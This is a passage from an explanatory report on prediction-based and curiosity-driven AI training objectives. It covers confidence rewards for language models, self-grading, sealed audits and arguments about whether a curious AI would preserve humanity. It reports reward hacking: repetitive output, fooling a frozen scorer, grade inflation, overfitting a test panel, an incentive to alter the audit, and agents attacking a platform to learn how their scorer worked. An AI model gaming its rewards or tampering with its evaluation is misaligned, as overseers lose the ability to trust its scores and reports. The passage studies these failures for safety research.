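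The bank has three such values, and the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit rules that people can inspect, whereas a trained network would make the choice unseen. Somebody still has to write the rule that decides whether the bank is likely to fail. Other cases have no such value. If a forecast below 50% makes people careless and raises the chance of an accident to 90%, while a forecast of 50% or more makes them careful and lowers it to 10%, every possible forecast is wrong. The scaffold can then only publish a forecast that is as close as possible to the chance that results from it.

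Training that rewards only accuracy could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* bounds the probability of this by taking the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with the same training loss, and multiplying it by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 100 times more common, the risk would be at most 1 in 10,000.

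Those figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on the real ones. The paper argues that the first number is tiny, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors in the same direction, and that the second is modest, because training contains no signal that favours harm. The first argument is weaker where a single forecast can cause the harm, so the paper limits its claim to harms that require coordination or very large errors. It does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of larger systems built around the predictor. A scaffold that combines the predictor with an AI agent may itself be an agent.

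LawZero says the result shows that accuracy and safety support each other, with no trade-off. That is a fair summary of the theory if its assumptions hold, but several of those assumptions concern how real networks learn, and the paper says developers will have to test these on a concrete system. In late July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic magazine profile, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

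## Language models trained on their own confidence (2024–2026)

LawZero wants its predictor to learn only from data that its own answers can't affect. In 2025, several other groups took nearly the opposite approach with language models, rewarding a model for its confidence in its own answers to problems. This is the clearest working case of self-produced data. A language model adds each token (a word or part of a word) it writes to the text it reads before writing the next one, so each token is also its next observation.

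A reward for confidence is a predictive objective in this setting. Suppose the model gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p(v)$ and then draws a token at random with those probabilities. Its expected log loss is

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 p(v),$$

the entropy of its own forecast. In ordinary training, developers calculate the log loss on text that people wrote, so the model can lower it only by predicting better. On text that the model writes itself, it can also lower the loss by writing something more predictable.

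### How to score confidence

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, reward a model for low entropy, averaged over the $T$ tokens of its answer:

$$R = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t).$$

They call the method RENT. Intuitor, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, published in the same month, uses "self-certainty" instead:

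$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t).$$

Here $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so the reward measures how far each forecast is from a blind guess. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the two measures compare as follows:

| Forecast for the next token | Entropy, in bits | Self-certainty, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each token | 2 | 0 |
| 70% for one, 10% for each of the others | 1.36 | 0.62 |
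| 97% for one, 1% for each of the others | 0.24 | 2.99 |

If people continue the text in the proportions of the middle row, a model that forecasts 97% for the most likely token has a loss of 2.02 bits per token on human text, compared with 1.36 for a model that forecasts those proportions. On its own text, the overconfident model has a loss of only 0.24.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on final answers rather than token probabilities. The model answers each problem 64 times, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. TTRL, RENT and Intuitor all use the same kind of reinforcement learning, without supplied correct answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

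*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reviews many variants. One, by Agarwal and colleagues, can reward the log-probability of the tokens the model wrote, which is the negative of the log loss.

### Gains without correct answers

These rewards produced large gains on mathematics problems. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, without showing it the solutions. Its accuracy on those problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The same method slightly lowered the model's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B improved less, with its average accuracy across four benchmarks rising from 26.8% to 35.0%.

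Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and also tested it on programming tasks, which it hadn't practised. They trained another copy with the correct answers for comparison:

| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Trained with correct answers | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
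| Trained on self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Part of such gains has little to do with reasoning. Before training, a smaller model in the same study solved 0.2% of a set of school problems because it mostly produced repetitive nonsense. After training, it solved 71.1%, presumably because it had learned to give its answers in a usable form rather than to do arithmetic.

Prabhudesai and colleagues checked for this by rewarding a model only for putting its answer in the required format. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with either the format reward or random rewards, and 57.7% with RENT. About a third of RENT's gain was therefore achievable without information about confidence. The remainder depends heavily on AIME, where accuracy rose from 11% to 27%, or by about five problems out of 30.

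### Sharpening what the model already favours

It may seem odd that a model can improve without any new information. He and colleagues explain this as sharpening, which makes the answers a model already prefers more likely. Let $p$ be the share of its answers that agree with the majority. If training held the current majority answer fixed as its target and ran to the best result, the share would become

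$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model close to its previous version. With $\beta = 1$, a share of 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Actual training moves only part of the way in each round. He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100% if the majority answer never changes and every round increases its share.

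Suppose a model faces ten problems. On seven, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. On the other three, it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 34%. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most likely answer, so it is always right on the seven and always wrong on the three. Its accuracy rises to 70%, although it has learned no new answers and can no longer get the other three problems right.

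According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy rewards are informative only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems at hand. The votes alone can't show whether confidence and correctness are correlated. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the lack of a formal framework for this as an obstacle to designing such methods.

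He and colleagues tested the sharpening account by training a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong.

Sharpening each problem separately can't explain everything, though, because Zuo and colleagues found that trained models became more accurate than the original model's majority vote, which would be the limit in the ten-problem example. Training on one problem must therefore sometimes change the answer to another. In another study, He and colleagues observed this directly. After they trained a model on six problems where the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Those two were favourable cases, because the model had also switched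 to the right answers when trained on them alone.

### When the gain turns into a loss

With longer training, the model's confidence keeps rising but its accuracy falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting worked at least as well as training with correct answers. Later, agreement with the majority kept growing, but the agreed answers were more often wrong. The study varied four training settings across five confidence rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

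How a model fails depends on the reward formula. One method rewards the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learns to give very short answers. Entropy rewards average over tokens, so a model can improve its score by adding predictable tokens. After a phrase has occurred several times, its next repetition is nearly certain, so models trained on these rewards filled their answers with repetition. Zhao and colleagues also tried an entropy reward and report that training collapsed.

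The repeating model resembles the robot that plays a familiar sequence on its own screen. Training made repetitive answers more common because they scored better than others, and there is no sign that the model planned this.

Self-certainty and majority voting failed more slowly, but self-certainty has its own exploit. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score the answers. After about 100 steps, the model being trained began to append a second problem, already solved, to each answer. The copy assigned high confidence to this extra text, so the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by updating the scorer along with the model, and concluded that this protects the reward from exploitation. Their evidence supports that conclusion for the exploit they saw and the length of training they tried. A later study by He and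 colleagues found that self-certainty also eventually made a model worse.

Models also differ in how long they can train before collapsing. Under majority voting, the original Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B's rewards were almost entirely wrong by step 200, while those of a related model that had received further training stayed above 80% correct. He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a test, which takes little compute, of which models will benefit from reinforcement learning with correct answers. It predicted this well, but only seven models were tested and all were small, so the step counts may not carry over to the leading models of 2026.

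### Why more problems make it worse

He and colleagues found that, surprisingly, training was less stable with more problems. It remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems was safe even when they chose ones where the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model still improved on other tests. This helps to reconcile the failures with the early successes, since Zuo's and Prabhudesai's groups trained on small benchmarks such as the 30 AIME problems.

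Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of numbers through the parameters that problems share. Suppose every problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds that the model answers + to problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v.$$

The parameter $u_i$ affects only problem $i$, whereas $v$ pushes every problem, with strength $\lambda$, towards the same answer. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, but $v$ receives all of it. Adding problems therefore slows the sharpening of each one, which gives a slight accidental bias in $v$ more time to grow.

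If the model votes with three answers per problem, the average push on a problem's log-odds is

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of answering +. The push favours whichever answer is ahead. A shared bias grows while the model is undecided, with $p$ between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks once it is more certain. If the problems all start with the same degree of confidence, half leaning each way, collapse becomes likely above roughly

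$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(0.096/F)}$$

problems. The 0.096 is the largest value that $F$ can take, and Ding obtained the 2.6 from simulations. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial preference of 62%, $F$ is 0.058 and the formula gives about 500 problems. Ding's simulations gave 536. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the number to about a quarter.

Ding then trained a small network to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. With majority voting as the reward, the network often collapsed into giving the same answer to every input. A second version also read the digits with the two halves swapped and subtracted one result from the other, which cancels any push towards the same answer on all inputs. This version never collapsed. When Ding put such a push back in, the collapses returned, which is good evidence that the push causes them.

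The theory is less useful for forecasting, since predictions from the untrained network's parameters matched the outcome in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. When Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced, the network no longer gave one answer to everything, but it sorted the inputs by a pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance. Nobody has tested the explanation by removing the shared push from a full-sized language model.

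### Models that grade themselves

In the experiments so far, the reward comes from a model's probabilities or votes. Africa and Ting let the model state a grade for its own work. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements:

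- Control: the model only does the task, and an external score of its answer sets the reward.
- Honest: the model also grades itself, but the reward is still the external score.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade, from 0 to 1, is the reward.

Africa and Ting's condition for wireheading, from the first section, applies here. The model can always give itself a grade of 1, which earns the maximum reward, while an honest grade for imperfect work earns less. On summaries, Llama's self-grades soon averaged about 0.95, while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model.

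Grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average external score. On summaries it was about 0.92 when the self-grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. Africa and Ting attribute the difference, 0.37, to the model's control over its reward, because everything else was the same. They treat the remaining 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence. That may somewhat overstate the overconfidence, since the external score measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was only about 0.20.

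A model could write an excellent summary and still give itself a grade of 1, but the reward gives it no incentive to write well. Mistral still answered 75% of its arithmetic problems correctly while inflating its grades. The experiment therefore shows that these models learn to inflate grades when grades are the reward, but not that they give up a task they could have continued without losing reward.

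Self-assessment can work better when answers are easy to check. A study by He and colleagues used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model judged its own solutions under a separate prompt, and its verdicts set the reward. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking and its verdicts became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered. It solved more puzzles than a model trained with an entropy reward. Success also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. A basic version learned with only one of two checking prompts, while an instruction-trained version learned with both.

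A check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement is safer still. In majority voting, a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gets a larger share of the votes in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the answers, which can change which answer wins the vote. The tools add information that the votes don't contain, but the method works only for problems that a tool can check.

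### Model collapse

The failures so far resulted from a reward, but a model can also get worse just by learning from text that earlier models wrote. Shumailov and colleagues described this "model collapse" in 2024. Ding treats it as related but distinct, because it develops over generations of models rather than during the training of a single model.

Suppose a phrase occurs in one document out of 1,000, and each model perfectly reproduces the frequencies it learned, then writes 1,000 documents from which the next model learns. There is a 37% chance that none of the first model's documents contains the phrase, and then no later model can produce it. Over many generations, the chance of losing the phrase rises to 99.9%, and in the remaining 0.1% of cases it spreads to every document. Yet its expected frequency stays at one in 1,000 throughout, because nothing pushes the models in either direction.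 A confidence reward, by contrast, pushes systematically towards whatever the model already favours, even if the model writes an unlimited amount of text.

Fresh human data reverses some of this loss. If people write 100 of the 1,000 documents in each generation, a lost phrase has a 9.5% chance of returning per generation. Filtering out false statements improves the average generated document, but it can't bring back a phrase that no document contains. If the filter keeps the text that a model scores as most certain, it selects for confidence, much as the rewards in this section do. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because real networks don't copy frequencies perfectly.

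### Do language models minimise their own prediction error?

In 2026, some researchers argued that language models in general are agents that minimise their own prediction error. On this view, which resembles Friston's account of action, a model has no goal apart from prediction, and it produces output to make the world match its predictions. Its goals would be the predicted outcomes that depend on what it writes.

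Developers first train language models to predict text that people have already written, so the model can't make that text easier to predict. They then usually train the model further with rewards for helpful or correct answers, so prediction isn't the only objective that shapes it.

The argument fits the models in this section much better, because their training rewards low error on their own text. They repeated themselves or agreed on wrong answers, as one would expect of an agent that only minimised its prediction error. Ordinary language models don't generally behave like this, which counts against the strong form of the argument.

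Supporters also cite tests by Google DeepMind researchers, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified a scenario as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. Unethical behaviour was more common when the model treated the scenario as a puzzle or simulation than when it treated it as a possible trap. These results are consistent with a model that continues whatever story its situation suggests, but equally with one that has learned from rewards to do what its examiners seem to expect.

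Another problem, familiar from the dispute about dark rooms, is that any preference can be rewritten as a prediction that evidence doesn't change. If a model refuses a harmful request, one can always say that it predicted its own refusal. The argument is testable only if researchers can measure the model's predictions separately from its behaviour. For example, they could give a model two equally rewarded ways to finish a task, one of which makes the later replies of a user or program easier to predict. A model that minimises its prediction error should prefer that one, even if nobody has rewarded it for confidence.

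## Scoring progress on data the agent cannot touch (2026)

The language models in the previous section earned reward from text they wrote themselves, so they could raise their scores by changing the text. A sealed audit prevents this by using a fixed test set that the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect. The agent earns reward only when its model gets better at predicting the set's contents. In June 2026, two researchers published a preprint proving a limit on how far such a reward can overstate what the agent has learnt. The proof is very short, so the value of the result depends mostly on its assumptions.

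### First loss minus last loss

Let $E(\theta)$ be the average log loss of a model $\theta$ on the audit, and let $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ be successive versions of the agent's model. The reward at each step is the fall in the loss, $r_t = E(\theta_{t-1}) - E(\theta_t)$, which is negative when the loss rises. The total is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \big[E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_1)\big] + \big[E(\theta_1) - E(\theta_2)\big] + \dots + \big[E(\theta_{T-1}) - E(\theta_T)\big]$$
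$$= E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_T),$$

because every loss between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. If the robot's audit loss falls from 4.0 to 3.1, rises to 3.4 and then falls to 2.5, its rewards are 0.9, −0.3 and 0.9. They add up to 1.5, which is 4.0 − 2.5. The robot can't earn more by taking a longer route to the same model.

Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress lacks this property, because the agent's history keeps growing without penalty. The device with the hidden key can therefore keep producing reward. A sealed audit doesn't grow. The key still shortens the robot's own record, but the robot gets no reward for this unless the audit happens to contain strings encrypted with that key.

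The identity applies to an unweighted sum of rewards, but most learning agents give less weight to later rewards. If each reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ below 1, the total over an unlimited run is the first loss minus a weighted average of all later losses. The agent does best by lowering its loss early and keeping it low, so it still gains nothing by forgetting.

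### How much noise can pay

The audit may itself contain some noise. If an outcome $y$ has the true probability $q(y)$ and the model gives it $p(y)$, the expected log loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{relative entropy}}.$$

The second term is never negative, so no model can have an expected loss below the entropy. The agent's total reward therefore can't exceed its first loss minus the entropy.

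Suppose the audit asks for the results of fair coin tosses, and the robot's model initially gives heads a probability of 90%. Its expected loss is 1.74 bits per toss, and the lowest possible is 1 bit. The robot can therefore gain at most 0.74 bits, once, by correcting its false belief, and it gains nothing if its model starts at 50%.

The robot gains even less from watching static on a television in its room, because the static isn't in the audit. Watching it raises the robot's score only if the robot learns something from it that improves its predictions of the audit.

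### The margin for a finite test

So far, $E$ has been the expected loss over all the items that the audit might have contained. A real audit is a finite panel of items, and a model may do better on the panel than it would on others of the same kind. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between panel loss and expected loss for any model that the agent could reach. The total reward depends only on the first and last models, and the panel misjudges each by at most $\Delta$. So

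$$\text{total reward} \le \text{true improvement} + 2\Delta,$$

however many steps the agent takes.

A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a value for $\Delta$:

$$\Delta = R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R$ is a cap on the loss for one item, $n$ is the number of randomly drawn items, $N$ is the number of candidate models, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The formula holds only if the list of candidates doesn't depend on the panel.

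If designers never let a model give any outcome a probability below 1%, the loss is at most 4.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 512 items, 1,000 candidate models and 95% confidence, $\ln(2N/\delta)$ is $\ln 40{,}000$, or about 10.6, and $\Delta$ is 0.47. The margin, $2\Delta$, is about 0.94 nats. An agent that gains 2 nats on the panel has truly improved by at least 1.06 nats, but one that gains 0.9 may have learnt nothing.

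Four times as many items would halve the margin. Increasing the number of candidate models from a thousand to a million would raise it only to 1.20. But a neural network with a million one-bit parameters has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, which would raise the margin to about 239 nats. That is useless when the loss can't change by more than 4.6, and bringing the margin back to 0.94 would take about 33 million items. Counting every setting is crude because many behave almost identically. For some simpler types of model, the preprint shows how to count only the settings that differ noticeably, but it states that the guarantee can become empty for neural networks.

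The two researchers checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but not the statistical step that leads to $\Delta$. The largest panel error they measured for small families of models fell in proportion to $n^{-0.527}$, close to the $n^{-0.5}$ in the formula, though the formula overstated the size of the error.

### Paying for gains and ignoring losses

The preprint then tests what happens when designers drop an assumption, mostly with 20 runs of each experiment on small grid puzzles.

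If designers ignore negative rewards to avoid discouraging an agent from trying something new, a model that alternates between a good state and a bad one earns reward at every recovery and loses nothing at every relapse. In the experiment, the signed rewards added up to −0.07 nats, which was the true change. When only the gains counted, the same cycles earned 1.42 nats, an excess of 1.49, and more cycles would have earned more.

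Less obvious adjustments also break the identity. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, used learning progress to decide which task a network should practise next. They clipped the rewards at the 20th and 80th percentiles and rescaled them to lie between −1 and 1, to keep them on a convenient scale. This is harmless if the aim is only to rank tasks, but the sum of the rewards no longer measures improvement.

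### Scoring the agent's own data

If progress is scored on the agent's own data instead of the audit, a model can improve on the data it sees without getting better at anything else. Progress measured on the agent's own stream was 29 to 30 nats, about 40 times the 0.72 to 0.74 nats measured on the sealed audit. The gap was just as large when the stream was unbiased, so the agent didn't need to manipulate its data to produce it. With the strongest bias tested, performance on the audit got slightly worse.

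An analysis by Graves and colleagues helps to explain this. Training on an example almost always lowers the loss on that example, even if the loss on others rises. They showed that the expected gain on the training example is approximately the true progress plus a term for how much examples disagree about how the model should change. The sum of these gains over thousands of steps therefore includes a lot of adjustment that later steps undo. Measuring each gain on a second example from the same task removes the bias but makes the reward noisier.

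Rewards computed on the agent's own data stream can still work well despite noise. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) trained one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new one. These are about equal on static, so the agent earns little reward by watching it. Hou and colleagues report that their agent explored more of a three-dimensional maze and scored higher in Atari games than earlier methods did.

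They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the reward is at least proportional to information gain, and is zero when there is no gain. This keeps the reward from being too small when the agent learns, but doesn't limit how large it can be when the agent learns only a little. The agent can also still choose what it learns about, including easy patterns it creates itself. A sealed audit would reward learning those patterns only as far as it helped the agent with the audit's own items.

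### Learning the test instead of the subject

The margin of $2\Delta$ also fails if the agent can fit its model to the panel. In the most direct test, a model trained on a panel of 24 items appeared to gain 2.39 nats, while its performance on fresh items worsened by 1.50 nats. That panel was no longer sealed, and it was so small that even for 1,000 models fixed in advance, the margin would be 4.3 nats, almost the whole range of the loss.

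An agent can do something similar without seeing the items if it sees its scores. It makes a small change to its model, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this thousands of times. Some of the improvements are real, but others only fit chance features of that panel. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes how easily this kind of reuse makes a test set unreliable, and gives a method for reusing one safely.

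The preprint reports a test of this attack in a simplified task with a single grid cell, using 8,000 queries to a panel of 200 items. The gap between the improvement measured on the panel and the true improvement reached 3.24 nats, and exceeded the margin of 1.64 nats in all 20 runs. The gap exceeded the margin in every run with panels of up to 800 items, and in none with panels of 3,200 or more.

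This does not contradict the theorem, because the formula's margin of 1.64 is for 8,000 models fixed in advance, one per query. The attacker chose each model based on earlier scores, so it could have reached far more than 8,000. Designers who count queries will therefore underestimate $N$.

Several ways of releasing less information kept the gap below the margin:

| How the agent learns its score | Gap, in nats |
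|---|---|
| Exact score on the same panel every time | 3.24 |
| Score on a fresh random sample of items | 1.37 |
| Ladder: a new score only after a clear improvement | 0.00 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 |
| A single score | 0.00 |

*The Ladder* (2015) proposed the ladder for machine learning competitions, where entrants can overfit a public leaderboard in the same way. A fresh sample barely passes this test, because a gap of 1.37 nats is still nearly a third of the loss range.

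The stricter methods have drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Genuine learning usually proceeds in small steps, and a rounded or laddered score would hide most of them, leaving the agent without reward for long periods. A laddered score also never falls, so an agent that improved and then forgot everything would keep its reward, although it couldn't earn the same reward twice.

### Does the reward help an agent learn?

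A reward can be hard to exploit and still be a poor guide to what to study. The preprint compared several rewards by using each to choose training puzzles from 24 learnable families and 8 families of pure noise. The rewards included prediction error, the version of it with Pathak's features, and a novelty reward, which is high when a network can't yet imitate the output of a second, random network. After 5,000 training steps, the averages over 20 runs were:

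| How the system chose puzzles | Active grid cells correct | Training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Told which puzzles are learnable | 0.391 | 0% |
| Progress on the sealed audit | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniformly at random | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Novelty | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Prediction error with Pathak's features | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

The sealed audit clearly beat plain prediction error, but prediction error was a weak baseline because it is known to favour noise. Random choice, which needs no reward, came within 0.011 of the sealed audit. That difference is probably real, given how little the runs varied, but the experiment left little room to improve on random choice. Even a system given the identity of the noise puzzles did only 0.015 better.

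Avoiding noise also wasn't the method's main strength. A quarter of the families are noise, so random choice spends 25% of its training on them, and the audit reduced this only to 21.9%. Pathak's features reduced it further, to 17.9%, but led to worse accuracy, presumably because the system chose less useful puzzles among the learnable ones. The proposed method had one advantage over the others because its reward came from an audit and an audit also decided the comparison. The system could only choose puzzles and had no sensors to cover or way to make its own data, so the comparison provides no evidence about tampering.

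Graves and colleagues had also found in 2017 that choosing tasks uniformly was "a surprisingly strong benchmark". They suggested that the tasks on which a network is improving fastest dominate its training anyway. They tried rewards similar to the audit reward, based on progress at a final target task or across all tasks. These measured the right thing but were noisy, and early in training a network can't improve at a hard target whatever it practises. They concluded that progress is best measured locally, on the task being practised, but this kind of measurement overstated progress 40 times in the later experiment. The two findings are compatible, because a biased score can still rank tasks usefully. The preprint recommends using the audit for reward and a separate program to decide what to explore.

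In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that measured progress can be useful. They made two copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model. One, the teacher, wrote mathematics problems with answers, and the other, the student, trained on them for ten steps. The teacher's reward was the student's gain in accuracy on real competition problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. The teacher never saw these competition problems.

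Students that practised only on the real problems solved 9.6% of separate test problems of the same difficulty when allowed 32 attempts per problem. Adding the teacher's most successful questions to their practice raised this by 9.3 percentage points. Giving students four times as many attempts per problem in training, without the teacher's questions, raised it by only 2.8 points.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained three teachers with an intrinsic reward for questions of moderate difficulty. One of them produced questions of little or no use. The intrinsic teachers' questions also became repetitive, with a diversity score of about 11, compared with 35 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for real progress. Only 33% of the most successful questions came with a fully correct answer, compared with 55% of those from the intrinsic teachers, so a reward for correctness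 might have discarded some useful questions.

The audit wasn't fully sealed, because the teacher received scores from the same pool of real problems for up to 200 rounds. The gains on separate test problems suggest that it didn't just fit that pool. The totals also don't satisfy the identity, because the student returned to its earlier state after most rounds, so the teacher could earn reward for the same lesson again. The experiment shows that progress on unseen problems can guide a language model well, but it doesn't test how well such a reward would hold up against a system trying to exploit it.

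### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't determine what the audit should contain or who should hold it. An audit made of frames from the robot's own room would reward learning where the furniture stands. It would give no reward for learning a law of physics that didn't improve predictions of those frames, and the robot could become worse at everything else without losing reward. As with Looks's weights, the designers have to decide in advance what is worth knowing. They could add new items as the agent learns, but if the agent can influence which items they add, it can again earn reward from data that is hard at first and easy later.

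Even a good audit measures only log loss, which a model can improve without getting more answers right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions but always claims to be 99% sure can gain 0.78 nats by lowering its claim to 70%. This is a real improvement in its forecasts, though perhaps not the kind the designers intended.

The reward also runs out. If the robot starts with a loss of 3 nats and the entropy floor is 1, it can earn at most 2 nats in total. Near the floor, a change to its model is more likely to reduce its total reward than increase it, so it would do best to stop learning. As long as its model stays the same, nothing it does in the room affects its reward. Any other goal, however weak, would then determine its behaviour, which the theorem does not limit.

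The proof assumes that the agent can't alter the audit. If the robot could replace the items with black frames, its loss would fall from 1 nat to almost zero, and it would earn nearly another nat when honest learning would earn it nothing. So an agent with nothing left to gain from learning still has an incentive to reach the audit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they seemed mainly to want to understand how their scorer worked.

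## What such agents would do with people, and how people could keep control

The audit theorem limits how much reward an agent can earn, but not what the agent does to people while earning it. Some optimists think an agent rewarded for learning would protect people because they are interesting. An agent rewarded for correct predictions has less reason to protect them, since people are usually the hardest part of its surroundings to predict.

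### The claim that a curious AI would keep people

Schmidhuber has argued since the 2010s that intelligent machines would be fascinated by life and would want to preserve it, at least until they understood it. Elon Musk gave the best-known version of this argument when he introduced his company xAI in July 2023. He said that a "maximally curious" AI would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He preferred making an AI curious to programming it with moral rules, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

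Musk explained the argument at greater length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe will want to see what becomes of humanity. If it eliminated people, it would gain a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells but lose all the information associated with humanity. He called these outcomes probabilities, not certainties. He also said that people couldn't expect to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, but could try to give it the right values.

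Musk still recommended curiosity in an interview broadcast on 20 October 2026, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). A curious AI would treat human civilisation as a valuable example of evolution, and would watch people from a distance, as people watch chimpanzees in a reserve. By 1 December, in an interview with Tablet magazine that Huxiu also translated, he was suggesting that an AI could aim to maximise humanity's overall freedom of action. Unlike a merely curious AI, an AI with this aim would have a reason to leave people free even if it found them boring.

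### Are people the best thing to study?

Musk compared people with the rocks on Mars and with more copies of the same robot. People are much more interesting than either, but a curious AI would also consider everything else it could make from the same materials. Patel suggested that it might prefer whatever it could turn people into, or might build a million different kinds of robot. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. Valuing variety gives the AI a reason to keep people as one kind of thing among many, but not to give them much space.

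How much space they would get depends on what the AI learns from each additional person. Suppose it wants to estimate 1,000 numerical facts about people in general, such as their average reaction time. By a standard approximation in statistics, data from $n$ people provide about

$$\frac{1000}{2}\,\log_2 n$$

bits, plus a constant. Every doubling of the population therefore adds 500 bits, whether it is from 1,000 people to 2,000 or from 4 billion to 8 billion. The $n$th person adds about $721/n$ bits. If the AI could use the land and energy that support one person to learn 0.1 bits about something else, it would do best to keep about 7,200 people.

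These numbers are invented, and the formula treats people as separate examples of a fixed pattern. Real people form societies that keep changing, and a group of 7,200 can't have a stock market or a large city, so the AI might want many more. But the calculation shows why an AI that finds people interesting wouldn't necessarily find more people more interesting.

Musk's argument is stronger as a reason to think an AI wouldn't cause human extinction. An AI that doesn't know what it will want to study in a thousand years would lose a great deal by destroying the only known civilisation, and keeping a small part of it would take few resources. But this still assumes that living people are worth more to the AI than detailed records of them or the ability to recreate people later.

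People would also have to compete with data sources that the AI builds for itself. The device with the hidden key yields about a million bits of compression progress per round without involving any people. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that random noise is more complex than people by some measures. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a similar flaw, in that something people would find very boring satisfies them better than anything people would call interesting. Television static and encrypted strings both fit that description.

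The AI's interest in people may also fade, because a reward for learning stops once the AI has nothing new to learn about them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think that people and machines might eventually share an idea of what is interesting, but don't assume they will.

### From interest to good treatment

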